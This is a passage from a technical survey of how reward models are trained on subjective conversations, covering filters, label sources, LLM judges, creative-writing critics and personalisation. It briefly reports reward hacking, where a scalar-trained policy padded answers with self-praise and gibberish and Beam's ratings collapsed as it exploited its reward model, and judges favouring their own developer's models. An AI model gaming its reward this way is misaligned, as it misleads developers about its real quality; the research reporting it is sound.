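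Gupta and Joshi describe a case where weighting clearly beat filtering. A model learned from the majority vote among its own answers, with help from a verifier whose approved answers were correct only 25% to 39% of the time. Using the verifier's judgments to weight the votes improved on plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, while using them to discard answers made the results worse. A weak filter might likewise be more useful for weighting data than for discarding it, although nobody seems to have tried this with subjectivity.

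Developers can also keep all the queries and send checkable ones to a verifier and subjective ones to a reward model. The two possible sorting mistakes aren't equally harmful. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) tested reward models on mathematics. The one its researchers chose scored a wrong solution above the correct one on 136 of 4,919 problems, or 2.8%. The worst did so more than 12% of the time on a different set of problems. Those errors are less serious than sending the vegetarian question to a verifier with a single recorded answer, which would reject every good response on the other side. When it's unclear whether a query is checkable, the reward model is usually the safer choice.

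Xin tried something similar with verifiers. An exact text match gave the right verdict on only 60% of answers with units, while a checker that compared numerical values was right on all 340. For answers that ended in a full stop, a small language model did best. Choosing the most accurate verifier for each form of answer gave 97.1% accuracy on the answers it covered, but it covered only 56%. The 97.1% is probably too high because Xin chose the verifiers and tested them on the same labels.

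Sorting still requires someone to decide where the boundary lies. *Beyond Length Scaling* groups the instruction-following part of the PPE benchmark with preference tasks, but the benchmark's creators put it in the correctness half. Keeping several labels for each query makes such decisions easier to revisit and lets one collection serve both a lenient study and a strict verifier. The filter in *Vero*, for example, records each fault in a question as a separate flag, and its developers ignore particular flags on datasets where they know those flags are misleading.

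### Varying the threshold

No study seems to have varied the threshold of a subjectivity filter and retrained a reward model at each setting. The closest is *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), which filters for cultural differences instead. It keeps pairs on which a general reward model disagrees with annotators from a particular country, and its strictest setting keeps 10.7% of the data.

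Overall accuracy was highest at a fairly loose threshold of 0.70 and fell substantially at stricter thresholds of 0.30 and below, which the researchers attribute to a lack of training data. But on the preferences most specific to each country, accuracy was 53.7% at the strictest threshold and 20.8% at the loosest. The best threshold thus depended on the test, and stricter filtering changed both the kind and amount of data.

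*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) also comes close to answering this question, by removing filters from a preference dataset and retraining. Filtering by quality and task generally helped more than removing pairs whose labels contradicted a reward model's scores. But the researchers trained chat models directly on the pairs, and none of their filters separated subjective queries from checkable ones.

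To settle the matter, researchers could collect a large set of human votes on all kinds of request and label each pair on the four-level scale. They would train the same reward model separately on all the pairs, on levels 2 to 4, on levels 3 and 4, and on level 4 alone. They would then repeat the runs with the larger sets cut at random to the size of the smallest, to separate the effect of filtering from the effect of having less data. Further runs could test weighting and recovering pairs with two correct answers.

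The test needs its own subjective pairs, because *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* showed that correctness scores are a poor guide to performance on such pairs. People would have to choose the test pairs without using the filter, or the strictest training set would have an advantage because it resembled the test. The test should report results by topic, with enough pairs on software design, health and history to reveal a loss that an overall average would hide. At 65% accuracy, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way with 2,000 test pairs and about one with 10,000.

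If accuracy on subjective pairs rose as the filter became stricter, even with training sets of equal size, votes on checkable tasks would be interfering with the reward model. If accuracy stayed level, developers could leave those votes in. If it rose only with larger training sets, the main drawback of a strict filter would be the lost data.

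## How is a reward model trained on subjective conversations?

After a filter removes the checkable queries, training a reward model on the rest takes only a few steps. It is harder to know how accurate the model can be when people disagree, and where to get good labels.

### A complete recipe

Movva and colleagues trained reward models on five datasets whose labels come from very different sources:

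- LMArena, with votes from website visitors
- Community Alignment, in which annotators compared four answers that one model wrote to reflect diverse values
- HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic collection on helpfulness and harmlessness
- PRISM, in which annotators discussed contentious topics with 21 different models
- Reddit, where upvotes on comments stand in for choices

They first removed empty prompts and responses, text in other languages, and conversations of more than 2,048 tokens, which were under 1% of the data. Then they applied the subjectivity filter. For Reddit, they kept a pair only if the preferred comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. They took no more than 1,000 examples from each forum so that a few large forums couldn't dominate.

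They then randomized the order of the two responses in each pair. If the preferred response always came first, a statistical model could predict every label from position alone.

The researchers used ties to learn how responses differ, which requires no label, but left them out when estimating what people prefer. PRISM's annotators ranked four responses, and the researchers counted only the comparison of the best with the worst as a preference, treating the other comparisons as ties. The paper doesn't specify whether the reward models were trained on any ties, but the standard Bradley-Terry loss doesn't account for them.

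The reward model started as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. The researchers trained it with low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and adjusts small matrices added to them. They made one pass through the data, 16 examples at a time, and tried six learning rates and two sizes for the added matrices.

The resulting AUC ranged from 0.716 on LMArena to 0.833 on Reddit. This AUC compares pairs of responses instead of single responses. If response A won one pair and response B won another, the model ranks the pairs correctly when its score for A minus its score for B is larger in the first pair. For example, if the difference is 2 in the first pair and 0.5 in the second, the model ranks the pairs correctly but picks the wrong winner in the second, so its accuracy is 50%. AUC therefore tends to be higher than accuracy. On Community Alignment, the largest dataset,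 the AUC was 0.769 and the accuracy was 68.6%.

A larger starting model hardly helped. The best 8-billion-parameter version reached 68.7% on the same data, a tenth of a point more.

### Naming what predicts people's choices

Movva and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find the reasons behind people's choices. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that converts a long list of numbers into a short list of features, most of which are zero.

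They first turned each response into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtracted B's embedding from A's. They trained the autoencoder to compress this difference into 32 features, with about four of them nonzero for a typical pair, and to reconstruct the difference from those features. Its training data didn't include which response people preferred. To reconstruct the differences well, it had to learn the contrasts that recur across the dataset, such as a list against plain paragraphs. A feature's sign shows which response has more of the quality, so swapping A and B reverses the sign.

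The features start out as unlabelled numbers. For each one, GPT-5 read five pairs with high values and described what set the responses apart. It did this five times with different examples. A smaller model then read 300 other pairs and marked which response fitted each description better. The researchers kept the description whose marks had the highest correlation with the feature's values, and discarded the feature if even that correlation could be due to chance. On average, they kept 19.6 of the 32 features, compared with only 4.9 when they replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data. The average correlation for the autoencoder was just 0.33, so a description is only a rough guide to what a feature measures.

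Finally, a logistic regression predicted people's choices from the features.

| Dataset | AUC of reward model | AUC of embeddings | AUC of sparse features | Features' share of reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
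| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |

The shares average 67%. On LMArena, a few simple contrasts predict votes almost as well as a fine-tuned language model does. The contrasts do much worse on HH-RLHF. The embeddings also fall well short of the reward model there, partly because they leave out the prompt. Adding terms that combine prompt and response raised the embeddings' AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, but most of the gap to the reward model remains.

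Preferences for formatting and directness were the most consistent across datasets. With length held constant, headings, lists and bold type raised a response's predicted win rate on LMArena by 19 percentage points. On Community Alignment, a direct and relevant answer raised the predicted win rate by 36 points, and writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48. Other preferences varied by dataset. Jokes and slang helped on Reddit, while PRISM's annotators disliked an informal tone. The largest single effect on LMArena was a dislike of refusals.

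These are correlations, and a reward model can learn the wrong preference from them. On Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability was associated with a 34-point drop, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that these responses lost points because sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. A reward model trained on these pairs might penalise sustainability even in answers where it is relevant.

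To check the features, the researchers compared them with the reasons some Community Alignment annotators wrote for their choices. At least one of a pair's active features matched the reason 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. People often explain their choices briefly or badly, so a perfect match was unlikely.

### How much of the error is noise?

An accuracy of 68.7% is hard to judge without knowing how often people agree with each other, which Movva and colleagues didn't measure. They use the fine-tuned reward model's accuracy as their estimate of the best achievable result.

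Suppose the share of people who would choose A varies evenly across pairs, from 0% to 100%. Two people would then agree on 67% of pairs, and a model that estimated every share exactly would predict 75% of individual choices correctly, with an AUC of 0.83. Compared with that ceiling, the Community Alignment model achieved about three quarters of the possible gain in accuracy and four fifths of the possible gain in AUC. If people agree on more than 67% of pairs, the ceiling is higher and the model has more room to improve.

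The Reddit result is consistent with the idea that label noise affects the score. Reddit labels combine many people's votes, and the upvote rule removes close comparisons, whereas an LMArena label is usually one visitor's opinion. But removing close comparisons doesn't guarantee a high score, since PRISM's comparisons of best with worst also leave them out and its AUC was only 0.722.

Wedgwood and colleagues trained a small network on embeddings to predict the choices of three LLM judges on LMArena, Community Alignment and PRISM. It reached an AUC of 0.81 to 0.84, while the fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter reward models reached 0.72 to 0.77 on people's choices from the same three sources. The two studies prepared the data differently, but the small network scored higher even though it is a cruder predictor. Human choices are probably less consistent than the judges' choices, or depend on things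 that can't be inferred from the text of a response.

Noise and missing information are hard to tell apart using accuracy alone. The best evidence would be repeated votes on the same pairs, both by different people and by the same person on different days.

### Training a critic of creative writing

A generative reward model has to learn to write useful criticism as well as pick the right response. Jia and colleagues trained their creative-writing critic in three stages.

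They started with about 200,000 preference pairs, of which 30,000 concerned writing. They scored the writing pairs with a scalar reward model trained on the full collection, and kept about 10,000 in which the preferred piece scored high and well above the other. This filter removes doubtful labels, but it also removes pairs on which the scalar model disagreed with people, so the new critic wasn't trained on many of the cases where it might have improved on the scalar model.

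The second stage gave the model critiques to imitate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 1,000 pairs in both orders, and the researchers kept the 500 pairs for which it chose the preferred piece both times. They then trained Qwen3-32B-Base, a model with no previous training as a chat assistant, on the resulting 1,000 critiques.

The third stage used reinforcement learning to reward the model for agreeing with people's preferences. The model wrote several critiques of each pair. If it scored the preferred piece less than two points higher out of ten, the reward shrank in proportion, so a lead of 0.5 earned a quarter of the full amount. Another reward kept the scores within range. After the second stage, the model had favoured whichever piece came second, and reinforcement learning brought its choices close to an even split. The researchers also adjusted the size of each update to stop the balance from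 swinging between batches.

Training had to stop early because collecting enough useful pairs became too slow. A pair provides no training signal if all the critiques of it are right or all are wrong, so the training program discarded such pairs. Eventually it was discarding over 95% of pairs.

The finished critic was less accurate than the scalar model. It chose correctly on 57.5% of pairs from a test of cultural and creative writing and 54.8% of pairs from a test of everyday writing, such as social media posts. The scalar model scored 64.7% and 62.8%. Taking the majority verdict of eight critiques raised the critic's scores only to 59.2% and 57.6%. The scalar model had an advantage, however, because it had trained on about 20 times as many pairs.

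Yet training with the critic seemed to produce a better model than training with the scalar rewards. The researchers generated a group of responses to each request, picked one at random as a reference and had the critic compare every response with it. A response received a reward of 1 if it beat the reference and −1 otherwise. They skipped requests where the comparisons went overwhelmingly one way. The resulting policy model, Writing-Zero, scored 3.84 on the company's own writing test, compared with 2.83 for the same starting model trained with the scalar rewards.

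The scalar-trained model had learned to exploit its reward. Its responses were about 45% longer than Writing-Zero's and contained about seven times as much text explaining how well they met the request. Some of its output had become gibberish. It still scored higher than Writing-Zero on WritingBench, a public writing benchmark, so automatic scores can mislead when used to compare reward models.

The evidence for the critic is weaker when both policy models start from a model that already writes well. In an evaluation of 166 responses, people preferred the critic-trained model 28 times and the scalar-trained model 18 times, and rated the other 120 equal. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven nearly one time in five. The two models also differed in their training algorithm, so even a clear win wouldn't show that the written criticism was responsible.

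*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) compares Bradley-Terry and generative reward models on stories written for Reddit, using 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs. Both kinds of trained model reached 78% accuracy, while the best LLM judge without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%. Writing out reasons did not improve accuracy, but training on story comparisons did. These scores are far higher than those of the reward models tested earlier on writing pairs matched for correctness. Training on similar material may be one reason, but the tests also use different stories and labels.

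### Separate instructions for chat and reasoning

A reward model that handles all kinds of requests must identify those where correctness should come first. *RM-R1* has the reward model do this by classifying each request before judging the responses. The two classes are reasoning, which covers mathematics, code and questions that need several steps of inference, and chat, which covers most other requests.

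For a reasoning request, the model solves the problem itself and then compares both responses with its solution. For a chat request, it writes a list of criteria, gives each a weight and explains the weights. It then compares the responses on each criterion, citing quotations or summaries as evidence, and chooses the better response.

One request in the paper is for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The model classified it as chat and gave 40% of the weight to accuracy, 30% to comprehensiveness, 20% to clarity and 10% to helpfulness. It chose the response with fewer doubtful symptoms. An earlier version, trained without the stage of learning from examples, chose the other response because it was well organised and covered many symptoms. Huang and colleagues treat the symptoms of a disease as checkable in their four-level instructions, so the model's "chat" category is much broader than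 "subjective".

The reward model was first trained on about 8,700 examples of careful judging written by stronger models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for choosing the response labelled as better and −1 for choosing the other.

The developers tested the parts of this method on RewardBench, an older benchmark for reward models. Adding the classification step, in which the model identifies the type of request, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reasoning from 94.2% to 96.3%. Its accuracy fell from 93.0% to 92.3% on ordinary chat and rose from 82.5% to 82.6% on difficult chat. The step thus helped mainly on checkable tasks.

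The written reasoning as a whole was more useful. The full method averaged 81.2% across three benchmarks, compared with 77.4% for a version that used the same data and starting model but was trained to output only the winner. Those benchmarks mix correctness, safety and general helpfulness, so the gain may not carry over to judgments of taste. The smaller *RM-R1* models had uneven results on creative writing, which suggests that it often doesn't carry over.

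### Where LLM judges and people differ

LLM judges can label far more pairs than people can, but a reward model trained on their labels will learn the judges' preferences. Wedgwood and colleagues had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge the subjective comparisons in their combined dataset. Each agreed with people on 68% to 71% of pairs and with the other two judges on about 82%.

An agreement of 70% is respectable. The reward model trained directly on Community Alignment was no more accurate, though it was tested on different pairs. The higher agreement among the judges could mean that people are noisier, that the judges share biases, or both.

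To look for shared biases, the researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on all the data and compared how each feature affected people's and judges' choices. All three judges favoured responses about concrete structures and measurable processes, while people tended to prefer responses about flexibility and accepting uncertainty. On personal difficulties, the judges favoured emotions and empathy more than people did, and growth and resilience less. The judges also favoured refusals of sensitive requests more than people did, and Claude did so most strongly overall.

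Some differences had nothing to do with the content. GPT-5.1 chose responses from OpenAI's own models 12 percentage points more often than people did. All three judges favoured the second response, Claude in 61% of pairs and the others in 52% to 53%. The older Claude model that Jia and colleagues used favoured the first response instead. A correction for response order measured on one model may therefore not work for another.

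The paper also covers Reddit posts seeking legal and academic advice, where GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users only about 30% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Reversing every verdict would give about 70%, which matches the agreement on the other data, so the labels may have been reversed by accident. The researchers attribute the difference to taste. They report, for example, that Reddit users like short, informal academic advice and legal advice that encourages people to act for themselves, while GPT-5.1 prefers the opposite. These conclusions need checking before anyone relies on them, because they would be backwards if the labels were reversed.

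### Learning from users' next messages

People also show what they think of an answer in their replies. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on such replies from WildChat, the public collection of conversations that also supplied the queries for Infinity-Chat.

Most replies don't show whether the user was satisfied. In a sample of 10,000, about 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. The researchers had a language model sort replies into five levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction, with "neutral" as the default when the evidence was weak. They counted an engaged follow-up question as mildly positive. They also recovered 12,310 positive examples from the neutral group by finding replies that closely resembled a nearby positive one in the same conversation. They then dropped the remaining neutral replies, which left 186,000 labelled responses.

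Each label applies to a single response, so the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit. The reward model instead estimates three probabilities: that the label is above 1 (rejection), above 2 (a correction) and above 3 (engagement). The score is

score = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3)

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. This is the expected level of satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 4, so it can be interpreted on its own, unlike a Bradley-Terry score. On 948 responses from other conversations, these scores separated satisfied from dissatisfied users much better than conventional reward models did. The test somewhat favoured the new model because the test labels came from nearly the same procedure as the training data.

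The 8-billion-parameter version predicted 62.5% of votes on the human half of the PPE benchmark, within the 59% to 65% range of the conventional models in the comparison. It did better on correctness, with the highest result at 65.6%. This fits the source of the labels, since users often reply to point out a mistake but seldom to say that they would have liked a warmer tone. Peng and colleagues didn't remove checkable queries, so their result is weak evidence of how well replies would work as labels for subjective conversations alone.

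When the amount of data was held constant, models trained on replies from ten times as many users were consistently more accurate.

A very small number of bad labels also had a large effect. Users often complain when a model refuses a harmful request, so the researchers corrected the labels in 572 cases where the refusal was justified, about 0.3% of the data. With the correction, the 4-billion-parameter model preferred the proper refusal in 90.4% of test pairs, compared with 28.5% without it. However, its accuracy on harmless requests that deserved an answer fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

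### Cleaning millions of existing pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* gathered 40 million public preference pairs instead of collecting new conversations. It kept 26 million after deciding which labels to trust, then trained ordinary Bradley-Terry models on them.

People checked a small part of the data. For each pair they saw a language model's notes on the type of task, how objective and how controversial it was, and what a good response should offer. They could use search engines and other language models but had to make the final decision themselves. The developers then trained a reward model, tested it on the checked pairs, and retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool, taking more where the model was wrong or less confident. They retrieved eight pairs for each wrong prediction. If the model gave the correct choice a probability p above 0.5, they retrieved 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up,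 so a probability of 0.9 led to one new pair and 0.6 to four. Language models labelled the new pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The developers ran this cycle eight times.

For the remaining millions of labeled examples, the developers relied on agreement between the existing label, their reward models and the language models, with no further human checks.

Adding more data did little on its own. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncleaned pairs didn't improve on the first reward model. A separate experiment compared ways of checking labels by hand. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, the average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points. It rose by 1.1 points when they also had the notes, and by 3.2 when they had both the notes and the tools. Some of that gain surely came from fact-checking, which doesn't help annotators choose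 between two poems.

The finished models also predicted human votes well. The best 8-billion-parameter version predicted 77.3% of the votes in PPE, compared with 64.2% for two 70-billion-parameter models from other developers. A version built on a different 8-billion-parameter model reached 70.6% with the same data, so the starting model accounts for part of the lead. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the best result to 79.8%, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong.

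Removing or reversing labels that contradict the reward model makes a dataset more consistent, but in subjective data it risks erasing less common tastes along with mistakes. Benchmark scores can't show which tastes were lost.

### Fresh labels every two weeks

All the datasets described so far are fixed, but the policy model changes as it trains and soon writes responses unlike those that people judged. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company kept its labels up to date while training Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters.

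Every two weeks, annotators judged new responses from the latest versions of Beam and from comparable models on 200 to 300 prompts. They rated nine qualities, including correctness, coverage, focus, clarity and tone, and also compared each response with a reference answer. Five people judged every pair. The final label was the average of the three judgments that agreed most, which reduces noise but also hides disagreement.

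One general factor explained most of the ratings and correlated 0.95 with overall preference, which supports giving each response a single score. But the importance of individual qualities changed as Beam improved. Coverage mattered most at first, then counted for less while focus counted for more, presumably because the later responses already included what people needed. A reward model fitted only to the early labels would have kept rewarding extra material.

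Reflection AI used the labels to calibrate two automatic judges, one for testing and one for training. The training judge is a generative reward model that compares Beam's response with a fixed reference answer and picks one of five levels, from strongly worse to strongly better. Beam's response always appears in the same position for a given prompt, so any advantage from that position affects all the responses in a group and largely disappears when the training algorithm subtracts the group's average. The company had also tried scoring responses one at a time, but the scores within each group covered only about a quarter of the available range.

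Even with regular calibration, the first attempt failed. Beam's ratings peaked early and then collapsed as it learned to exploit the reward model. In a second attempt, with stronger judges and better reference answers, the ratings levelled off too soon. The reward model favoured longer responses, so the final version penalised length, along with habits such as needless follow-up questions. With these changes, the ratings rose throughout training.

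The testing judge predicted that people would prefer Beam to a rival model, GLM-5.2, 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred it 56.3% of the time. These overall rates match closely, but a judge that was wrong about many individual pairs could produce the same rate if its errors in each direction cancelled out.

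## What if people disagree about which answer is better?

The reward models described so far produce one verdict for all users. This works when people want similar things, but not when groups want opposite things.

Suppose 60% of users always choose travel advice written as a list and 40% always choose prose. A Bradley-Terry model trained on their pooled votes will score lists higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, so it will predict a 60% chance that any given user chooses the list. That matches the group's overall split, but each user's actual chance is either 100% or 0%.

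A policy model trained on these scores will favor lists, by an amount that depends on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model wrote lists half the time, the best trade-off between reward and penalty gives lists odds of 1.5^(1/β) to 1, where β is the weight of the penalty. The trained model then writes lists 60% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.1. Writing only lists gives 60% of users the format they prefer, while a random 60/40 mix gives users their preferred format only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. To do better than 60%, the model needs information about the user.

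Pooling also hides how strongly people prefer one answer. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) assumes that each annotator has a personal utility for each response, that choices include random noise, and that the reward model learns from the average choice. Suppose lists are worth 2 points more than prose to the 60%, while prose is worth 5 points more than lists to the 40%, perhaps because they use screen readers. The first group picks lists 88% of the time and the second 0.7% of the time, so lists win 53% of the votes, even though prose has the higher average utility by 0.8 points. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) cite a general proof that Bradley-Terry training on such mixed data ranks responses by how often they win, which can differ from ranking them by average utility.

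With three options, one score per option may not fit the votes. For example, one third of people might rank lists over prose over tables, another third prose over tables over lists, and the rest tables over lists over prose. Lists then beat prose, prose beats tables, and tables beat lists, each two thirds of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so the best fit gives all three formats the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

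### Taste, mistakes and missing preferences

The Bradley-Terry model treats a minority vote as noise. This is reasonable if the annotator misread an answer, but not if the annotator wanted something different from the others. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined which is more common. They used the individual judgments behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. For HelpSteer2, they included pairs that the published version leaves out because annotators disagreed too much. They counted a pair as divided if annotators favoured different responses, unless all the preferences were slight. By that definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided.

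Three of the researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and assigned causes. A pair could have several.

| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
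| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Over 75% of the disagreements involved taste or an unclear request. For example, one user told the model to pretend to be a database server. In one response, the model introduced itself as a server, and in the other, it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Annotators who disagreed about this pair probably interpreted the request differently, and a clarifying question could have settled what the user meant.

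The researchers guessed at these causes, since nobody asked the annotators. The researchers agreed with each other only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ratings alone can't separate taste from error. Wang and colleagues' *Diffusion Reward Models* found that in the HelpSteer2 data, annotators' ratings of the same response differed by at least two points out of four in 43.5% of cases for helpfulness and 42.0% for correctness. If disagreement were mostly taste, correctness ratings should differ much less. Some annotators may have missed errors, or let their general opinion of a response affect the correctness rating.

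People also sometimes choose without having a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched the PRISM data for pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. In 136 of 683 pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classify the first case as the absence of a preference. They think the second annotator formed an opinion on the spot, seeing the answer as balanced one time and evasive the next.

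Such instability may not average out. In a second dataset, of harmfulness ratings for prompts, the less consistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower. Removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale could explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings, though, because someone who rates nearly everything 100 looks both strict and consistent.

Asking people to repeat a comparison helps distinguish their stable preferences from passing ones. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response 73.9% of the time if they had originally called it much better, and 58.6% of the time if they had called it slightly better. If we ignore ties, even a perfect model of one person would correctly predict only 74% to 85% of that person's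 strong preferences and 59% to 71% of the slight ones. Ten people are too few for precise limits, but the results suggest that much of the error in predicting slight preferences would remain even if every user had a personal reward model.

A standard reward model's scores don't show when people disagree about which response is better. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's average ratings and measured the gap between its scores for each pair of responses. The gap averaged 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 when they agreed on a tie, and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one response and some the other. A policy model trained on those scores would get nearly as much reward for pleasing one side of a disagreement as for pleasing everyone.

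### Giving the reward model a criterion

*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* uses subjective comparisons from LMArena. Both responses were usually acceptable, so most votes probably weren't rejections of a bad answer. The researchers wanted to know whether the winning responses had anything in common.

The researchers showed GPT-4o each pair of answers and had it write reasons for preferring A and reasons for preferring B. They then used the actual votes to sort these into reasons for the winner and reasons for the loser. Next, they used an algorithm that groups similar texts to divide all the reasons into two clusters, and checked whether the clusters matched the winners and losers. The match scored 0.001, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They conclude that people have no unified preference on subjective requests, since some want detail where others want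 brevity.

The score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the clusters may not match the split between winning and losing. They might instead separate comments on content from comments on style. Even if they had separated detail from brevity exactly, and detail had won 65% of the time, the score would have been only about 0.09. The seven reward models mentioned earlier also predicted 60% to 69% of these votes, so the voters do share some taste.

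Their remedy is a reward model that takes a criterion, such as "prefer concise responses", along with the prompt and both responses, and estimates which response fits the criterion better. Each comparison supplies two training examples with opposite labels, one with GPT-4o's reasons for response A and one with its reasons for response B, so the model can't succeed by learning what most people like.

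| Model | Criterion matches the vote | Criterion opposes the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B trained on votes, no criterion | 62–65% | not applicable |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the criterion | 93–95% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1, given the criterion | 95–96% | 88–89% |
| Qwen3-4B trained with criteria | 97–98% | 97–98% |

The two large judges did worse when the criterion opposed the majority vote, so their default preferences, which resemble the majority's, seem to influence their judgments even when they are instructed otherwise. Training with criteria removed that bias.

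The 97% measures how often the reward model matches a criterion to the right response, not how often it predicts people's choices. GPT-4o saw both responses before writing each criterion, so the criterion describes how they differ. Predicting what a stranger will choose is much harder, and the 62–65% accuracy without a criterion is a better guide to that. A real user would also state a preference before seeing the responses, and it might apply to both of them or to neither. To imitate this, the researchers removed some criteria, added irrelevant ones, or replaced some with points in favour of the other response. Accuracy fell to between 90% and 96%, but GPT-4o had still written all the criteria. A more realistic experiment, still missing, would ask people what they like and then test whether their own words predict their later votes.

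A criterion can still change the outcome greatly. When the reward model ranked 12 chat models for users who like detailed analysis, DeepSeek-R1 came first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet last. For users who like concise answers, the order of those two was reversed. A single leaderboard or reward has to favour one of these groups or compromise between them.

The method works best when the model sees both responses together. A version that scored each response separately reached only 75% to 78%, perhaps because "more detailed" means little without something to compare with. Reinforcement learning usually needs a score for each response, so a developer would have to compare every response with a reference, as Writing-Zero does.

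### When the request itself shows the preference

Users often show in the request what kind of answer they want, and a reward model should then need no separate criterion. Zhou and Li (2026) tested this in *RMGAP* with 1,097 sets of four responses. Each set answers one question in four styles, which vary in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model wrote a request for which that response is the best of the four. In one set about armed robbery, a request for a precise legal definition goes with a short, formal answer, and a request for a community workshop for teenagers goes with a long, casual one. Each request also has two paraphrases.

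The best of 24 reward models and judges picked the intended response in 70.0% of pairs. When they had to choose the best of all four responses, where guessing gives 25%, none exceeded 49.3%. The rankings also depended on how the request was worded. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the most accurate model on pairs, ranked the four responses in the same order for all three versions of a request 58% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a far larger model that wrote out a full ranking, matched its accuracy but gave the same order only 16% of the time.

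Disagreement between people can't explain these results, since each request states or implies what the person asking wants. The Skywork model did worst on mathematics and coding, at 65.9%, compared with 73.1% on ordinary chat. Zhou and Li had checked the mathematics and coding answers for correctness, so the answers differed only in style. Zhou and Li suggest that proofs and programs leave less room for differences in style, which makes the right choice harder to spot. Another possibility is that reward models have learned to judge such answers by their correctness and have learned little about their other qualities.

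However, language models wrote the requests and the responses, and no user voted on them. Other language models checked the sets, and people inspected about a fifth of them. In some of the apparent errors, two styles may have suited the request equally well.

### Learning what one person likes

If the user hasn't stated a preference, in the request or elsewhere, the reward model has to infer it from past behaviour. *Personalized RewardBench* tests how well current models can do this. Each of its 2,830 questions comes from a different user and has a list of points that the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered those points and one that avoided them. Annotators rated both highly for accuracy, but for meeting the user's wishes they gave the responses that covered the points about 4.9 out of 5 and the others about 1.5.

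Without any information about the user, the best model picked the right response 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. This is probably due in part to general quality, because annotators also rated the preferred responses somewhat more helpful. Adding the user's earlier questions to the reward model's input made it less accurate. It did better when another model first used the history to write a list of what the user probably wanted. With the user's real list, accuracy was nearly perfect, but this is circular in the same way as the 97%, because the responses were generated from that list. Reward models trained with five personalisation methods were only 49% to 68% accurate. This was a hard test for them, because they had been trained on different data and the benchmark has just one question per user.

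Movva and colleagues took a narrower approach and asked which features of a response divide people most. They used the features that their sparse autoencoder had found in Community Alignment, where many annotators rated enough conversations for individual analysis. For each feature they fitted

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a + b(person) × feature + g × length)

Here b(person) is one annotator's weight for the feature, and annotators' weights follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation t. A larger t means that people differ more, and t = 0 would mean that everyone gives the feature the same weight.

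| Feature | Mean weight m | Spread t |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 |
| Drafts in plain prose, without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 |
| Emphasis on environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 |
| Avoids discussing food | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Annotators disagree about prose versus lists far more than about anything else. Most prefer lists, but the researchers estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. They inferred this from the part of the fitted bell curve that lies above zero, not from a count of people. The preference also varied significantly with age, gender and education.

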